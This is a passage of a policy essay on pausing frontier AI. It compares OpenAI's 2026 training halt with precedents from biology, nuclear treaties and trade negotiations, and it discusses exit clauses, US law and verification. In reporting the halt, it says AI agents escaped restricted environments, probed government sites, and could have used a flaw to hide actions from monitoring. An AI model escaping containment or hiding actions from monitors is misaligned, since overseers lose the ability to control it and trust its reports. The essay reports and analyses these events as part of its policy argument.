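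OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's two conditions for resuming. Staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and do further red-teaming, meaning attempts to break through the company's own defenses. In a separate statement, quoted in Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

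Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI dates the pause from September 20, but Condon reports that the company decided on the wider halt on September 25, which would mean much of its research stopped for only about six days. OpenAI also chose to train a new model from scratch instead of continuing with the one that had escaped.

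OpenAI was still writing its general rules when it restarted. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines were preliminary, and the company said it was working on a framework to codify them. It could restart three days later because its two conditions concerned a particular fault and didn't require it to establish that training a more capable model was safe in general.

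### Who approved the restart, and who could check

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. Everyone with a say is therefore inside the company or on its board. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, appears to discuss an earlier halt that summer. It calls the exit condition circular because OpenAI would stop until it had specified safeguards that met its "Critical" standard, which it had never published. The post argues that outsiders would learn nothing from the result even if the company followed its process perfectly.

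On November 18 OpenAI described its procedures more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The reviewers examine both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet count on a model's alignment to prevent harm. It can also halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported these details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

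Outside organizations also test the most capable models, but 日本時事新聞 lists these tests under public release, whereas both pauses concerned training. If staff disagree about whether to publish an incident, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI has released much unflattering information under this policy, but outsiders still depend on the company to find and report its own failures.

OpenAI also didn't announce the restart until October 23, more than three weeks after training had resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed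 the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Outside reviewers can find problems that a company has missed, but to affect a restart, they would have to check the repairs before it happens.

### Speed and independence

| Halt | Time before work could resume | Who wrote the rules | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 7 months, on provisional terms; 23 months to the US guidelines | Biologists, then an NIH committee | Published guidelines and much of the evidence |
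| Pathogen funding, 2014 | 38 months | Federal officials, after public advice | Published criteria, but not the panel's members |
| Pathogen funding, 2025 | No new policy by the 120-day deadline | White House | The text of the order |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | What OpenAI chose to publish |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI | The same |

Much of the difference in speed seems to come from whether the people writing the rules were delaying their own work. The biologists at Asilomar were holding up their own experiments, and OpenAI its own products. In 2014 and 2025, the officials who had to finish the policy lost little while researchers waited. They could also expect more blame for an accident after resumption than for a study that never happened.

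But the people who lose most from delay are also tempted to accept weak rules, so people who would suffer from an accident have good reason to distrust them. The 2014 process was more independent and more public than OpenAI's, but it lost much of that advantage once a secret panel began to apply the result. The Cambridge board may have done more for public trust than any other body in these cases, although it had no scientific authority. Its members had no stake in the research, heard both sides in public, and could have said no to it.

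### Why one funder or company can finish

OpenAI could set its conditions, judge that it had met them, and restart without anyone else's consent. Its leaders could settle any disagreement inside the company. This was like state A in the earlier example choosing a rule with no state B to bargain with. NIH had to consult far more widely, but its director could still issue guidelines that some members of the advisory committee disliked, and could withhold grants from institutions that ignored the guidelines. No organization created by an AI treaty would have comparable power over the United States or China.

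A company that resumed too early can also stop again on its own. OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again, and it can do so the same day, whereas a permanent cut in the cap under MIRI's draft treaty would need both governments' consent.

The biologists also had the advantage of not needing a single resumption rule for the whole world. The Asilomar statement was provisional, and the United States, Britain and other countries then wrote their own guidelines. A country with looser rules might attract some research or investment, but it couldn't expect to gain a decisive military lead. But if each government decided for itself when to raise an AI cap, the least cautious leading power would determine how quickly the others raised theirs.

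Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions should work out regulation with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominate frontier AI. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories in September 2026, but agreement might be hard to reach. Under such a pause, each company would need to know when the others could restart, and would need more than the others' word that they had stopped.

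## Nuclear treaties and commitment to terms not yet known

Governments in an AI pause would need the same assurance, and they would also be promising to accept resumption rules that nobody had written yet. Nuclear treaties offer some evidence about whether governments keep such promises. When countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, they didn't know how long it would last, because its drafters had left that decision to a later conference.

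### How the treaty became permanent

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. Italy, West Germany and others didn't want to give up nuclear weapons forever while five countries kept theirs. As a compromise, Article X called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect. A majority of the parties would then extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and their decision would bind the rest.

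The term the signatories left open was narrow. The conference could settle the treaty's length without changing anyone's duties, and a government that disliked the result could withdraw. Deferring the resumption rules of an AI pause leaves much more open, because the later body might decide what developers have to prove as well as when they may resume. Article X also made no provision for a conference in which neither option won a majority, a gap that AI negotiators should avoid.

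When the conference met in New York in 1995, the United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other countries preferred a series of fixed periods, so that they could demand progress on disarmament before each renewal. About 90 votes would have been enough, and more than 100 governments sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. They could have forced a vote, but a large, resentful minority would have weakened a treaty that any member could leave. They negotiated a package instead, and the parties adopted it without a vote. In return for the indefinite extension, it promised:

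- a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996
- talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons
- further efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals
- a stronger review of the NPT every five years
- work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction

The extension took effect immediately and was permanent, but most of the promises required years of further work. Governments finished negotiating the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Talks on nuclear material have hardly begun, and the Middle Eastern zone doesn't exist. The United States and Russia did dismantle thousands of weapons. However, the countries without nuclear weapons had given up the renewal vote, their best opportunity to demand more.

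They may have lost less than this suggests. To use non-renewal as a threat, they would have had to be willing to let the treaty lapse, and their own neighbors could then have built nuclear weapons.

The five-yearly reviews haven't given them much leverage either, because the reviews work by consensus. The latest ended on May 22, 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) notes that the draft would have reaffirmed the 1995 decisions. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that American delegates insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept. In 2022, Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying.

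Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure of the NPT review to both the dispute over Iran and the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The NPT stays in force after each failed review, so the nuclear powers risk little by resisting them.

An AI pause could repeat this if countries that are behind in AI accepted a permanent cap in exchange for a promise to share the benefits later. They would be safer if both sides carried out their commitments in steps. For example, the parties could renew the cap every two years, but only after the leading countries had provided the computing services they had promised.

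### Why a long future can delay agreement

A common argument is that agreements between states hold better when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a government that cheats risks losing many years of cooperation. Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* accepts this but adds that a long future also makes it worth holding out for better terms. If an agreement will last for decades, slightly better terms add up to a large gain, and waiting another year for them sacrifices comparatively little.

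In Fearon's model, two states first choose between two deals and then decide each day whether to comply. Cooperation is worth 1 a year in total. One state prefers a deal that gives it a share x, and the other prefers a deal that gives the first state only y. While neither gives way, they lose c₁ and c₂ a year from having no agreement. Both discount the future at a rate r, so a low r means that they care a lot about later years. If they don't settle immediately, the average delay in years is:

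(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Suppose x is 1, y is 0, and each state loses 5 a year without an agreement. The average delay is then one year at a discount rate of 10% and five years at a rate of 2%. The model also has outcomes in which one state gives way at once, so Fearon predicts long standoffs only in some cases.

The states also have to want to comply. Let a be what a state gains per year by cheating while the other complies, and let Δ be the number of years before the other notices and stops cooperating for good. A state with a yearly cost of c from having no agreement will comply only if its share is at least:

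a − (a + c) × e^(−rΔ)

Suppose cheating is very profitable, as it might be in AI, with a = 20, c = 1 and r = 10%. If the other side takes six months to notice, a share of about 2% is enough to deter a state from cheating. If it takes eight months, each state needs about 35%. If it takes nine months, each needs about 52%, so no division satisfies both. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small increase in the time it takes to detect violations can make an agreement impossible to sustain.

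Deferring the resumption rules leaves governments less to fight over at signing, because they choose only the initial cap and a first term. Fearon notes that states usually agree quickly on short-term measures, such as joint action to stabilize a currency, while border disputes can last for decades. A five-year pause should therefore be easier to sign than a permanent one with full resumption rules.

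But governments still have to agree on those rules later, and agreement may then be harder to reach. If the cap continues during the talks, governments that favor it lose little by waiting. In the example with a 10% discount rate, reducing each side's yearly loss from 5 to 1 increases the average delay from one year to five. If the cap instead lapses at a deadline, they lose more by waiting, but only if they believe the deadline will be enforced.

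Trade negotiations suggest this is difficult. Deadlines that negotiators set for themselves did little to extract concessions. But in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the main concessions came just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired in 1967. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators missed a similar deadline in 1990. Fearon suggests this deadline may have been less credible because the law allowed a two-year extension. Finke's plan for AI also allows a two-year extension, so governments might save their best offers for year 7.

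Deferral also makes compliance less certain. Governments sign without knowing what share of the benefits the later rules will give them. A government that expects half might comply for four years and then see a draft that gives it a tenth. If detection takes eight months in the example, that government would now rather cheat. Whatever its share, a government that expects the agreement to lapse has less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

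The early Cold War shows the risk that a government can delay an agreement because it thinks time is on its side. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up in an arms race forever, and that America shouldn't give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon sees this as holding out for a better deal despite the cost. An American president who thought China would soon run short of advanced chips could reason the same way about resumption rules.

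### The right to leave

A government worried about unknown terms can ask for a right to withdraw. Koremenos and Nau studied a random sample of 142 treaties in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that 60% of them had exit clauses, though fewer than half of the security agreements did. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months, so Finke's four months would be shorter than usual.

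The history of some exit clauses shows how differently they can work:

| Agreement | When a state may leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | End of 1936 at the earliest, on two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| NPT, 1968 | After extraordinary events, on three months' notice | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
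| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | After extraordinary events, on six months' notice | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | After extraordinary events, on three months' notice | Nobody withdrew, but it expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Three years after it took effect, on one year's notice | The United States left in 2020 and soon rejoined, then gave notice again |

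The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew from it because he wanted to defend the United States against terrorists and other states, and he judged for himself that this was reason enough. Russia called the decision a mistake but had no legal way to prevent it, and then declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a related treaty on missiles with several warheads. A government could similarly leave an AI pause by citing a rival outside the pause, and related agreements might then collapse.

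North Korea used withdrawal as a bargaining tool. It gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over nuclear inspections, and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States promised it two nuclear reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil in exchange for a freeze on its plutonium program. The deal later broke down, and in 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving and claimed it had only one day of notice left to serve.

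Many governments don't recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that an exit that breaks a treaty's conditions has no legal effect, so the state remains a party and may be violating its obligations. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but neither country withdrew, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor ready. The five extra years didn't help because relations between the two governments were getting worse. A two-year extension of an AI pause could fail for the same reason.

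The main argument for exit rights is that governments will join more readily, and may promise more, if they can leave an agreement that turns out badly. Huysmans (2018) notes that parties who fear unwelcome policy changes after joining may insist on a right to leave. Deferring the resumption rules creates this fear, so a pause without them probably needs an exit clause more than a complete treaty does.

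The main argument against withdrawal clauses is that governments can threaten to use them. If Washington or Beijing could leave at any time, each could demand changes to every draft of the resumption rules. Other governments would also have less reason to invest in an agreement that might soon end, which is a form of hold-up. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, but states still shouldn't reduce cooperation so far that nobody would ever want to leave.

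Schmidt finds that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. This might deter a country from leaving if it needs its partners' cooperation elsewhere, but it probably wouldn't deter a great power about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

Governments most need a way out once they have seen the rules, but a threat to leave does the most damage during the drafting. Negotiators could therefore forbid withdrawal while the body drafts the rules and allow it for six months afterward. A government that disliked the rules could give a year's notice during those six months. The Madrid Protocol's special right to leave likewise applies only after a conference has adopted new rules.

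The Paris Agreement shows that a delay on withdrawal can keep a country in after its policy changes. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it couldn't do so until November 2020. It was out for only 107 days before his successor rejoined. A similar delay in an AI pause would prevent a new president from lawfully ending it in the first months of a term.

### What would bind the United States at home

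A president can promise to follow a future organization's rules, but American companies and regulators have to obey American law. A US court considered this problem after the parties to the Montreal Protocol approved exemptions for methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide. For 2005, they initially allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses. They also agreed that governments should take existing stocks into account and keep use as low as feasible.

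The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), arguing that the agency had permitted too much new production without properly counting the stocks. The Clean Air Act allows critical-use exemptions only if they are consistent with the Protocol, so the group argued that the parties' later decisions were binding too.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American courts couldn't enforce later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol. The judges called the treaty's clause on critical uses an "agreement to agree". They reasoned that the later decisions were political commitments because they filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting its words.

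The judges gave the example of a treaty in which the United States, Germany and France promise to save fuel. If the countries' representatives later agreed on a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit, nobody would think the agreement had changed American law. The judges also worried that treating such decisions as law would raise constitutional problems, because Congress might have given an international body the power to legislate, or allowed it to amend a treaty without the Senate's consent. They avoided deciding whether Congress could do this deliberately.

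The ruling is narrow because it did not concern "adjustments", the faster changes to limits on listed chemicals, which the Clean Air Act includes in its definition of the Protocol. Both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions weren't adjustments. For methyl bromide itself, Congress was more cautious and told EPA to follow the Protocol's phase-out schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998, and not to be any stricter.

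For an AI pause, the ruling matters most if the US government wants to resume early. Suppose the organization hasn't certified that developers are ready, but an American regulator lets a company train with 10C operations anyway. A court would be unlikely to stop the regulator merely because the organization's rules forbade it. The Senate could consent to the treaty, but Congress would probably also need to pass a statute that:

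1. bans training runs above C and names the agency that enforces the ban
2. forbids the agency to permit larger runs until the organization has certified that the conditions are met
3. states which later decisions take effect automatically, within what limits, and which need a vote in Congress
4. lets companies or citizens challenge violations in court
5. keeps the ban in place if the president leaves the treaty, unless Congress repeals it

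The second item is probably easier to defend than a law that lets the organization tighten the cap as it likes. Congress would have written the ban itself and would use the organization's finding only as a condition for lifting it. But the Supreme Court hasn't settled how far Congress may rely on foreign bodies in this way. It would be safer for the US agency to check each finding and issue its own regulation under standards set by Congress. That would give the American government another chance to refuse.

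The fifth item matters because President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress. In 2023 Congress passed a law that bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court. An AI law could include a similar restriction, though a later Congress could still repeal the whole law.

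### Devices for an AI pause

Some ways of making the promise safer require only agreement on wording, so negotiators could use them now. For instance, they could limit the organization's mandate so that it can choose when the cap goes from C to 10C but can't add new restrictions or exempt a particular country. In Fearon's terms, this rules out the most lopsided divisions, the ones that tempt governments to cheat. But the parties would have to settle some of the bargain at the start.

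They could also guarantee each government a minimum that doesn't depend on the later rules, as the 2008 ivory sale did for southern African countries. A country with few advanced chips might receive a fixed amount of computing services every year. Leading countries might receive a guarantee that the cap would never fall below C. The United States could supply computing services from existing data centers, but as of December 2026 it hasn't agreed to any such exchange with China.

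Raising the cap in smaller steps would reduce what is at stake in each negotiation. In the model with a one-year average delay, halving the stake cuts the average delay to just under six months. Two such steps would take almost as long in total, but developers would get the first increase sooner, and everyone could learn from it before the second. The legal side is simple, but there is no agreed test for when to take a step.

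Inspectors could visit the data centers that governments declare, but no international system yet verifies how many operations went into a particular model. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

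Nuclear history supports starting with what governments can already check. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was practical partly because each side could detect the other's tests. Satellites later let the superpowers count missiles without inspectors on the ground. Soviet leaders, including Nikita Khrushchev, had resisted inspections because they expected the Americans to use them for spying. AI inspectors would be close to trade secrets and military systems, so governments on both sides would have the same worry.

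Shared control of chips would be the strongest commitment device, but it is the least ready. MIRI mentions switches and expiring licenses. Finke describes proposals in which each government holds digital keys that the others' AI infrastructure needs to run, though Finke's own plan doesn't rely on them. The keys would make it harder for a government to leave the pause and resume development, but a government could also withhold its key to win an unrelated trade dispute.

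The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the chip company Nvidia over suspicions that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this and argued publicly that chips should never have kill switches. A treaty with shared keys would require both governments to install the kind of mechanism that Beijing was then trying to rule out.
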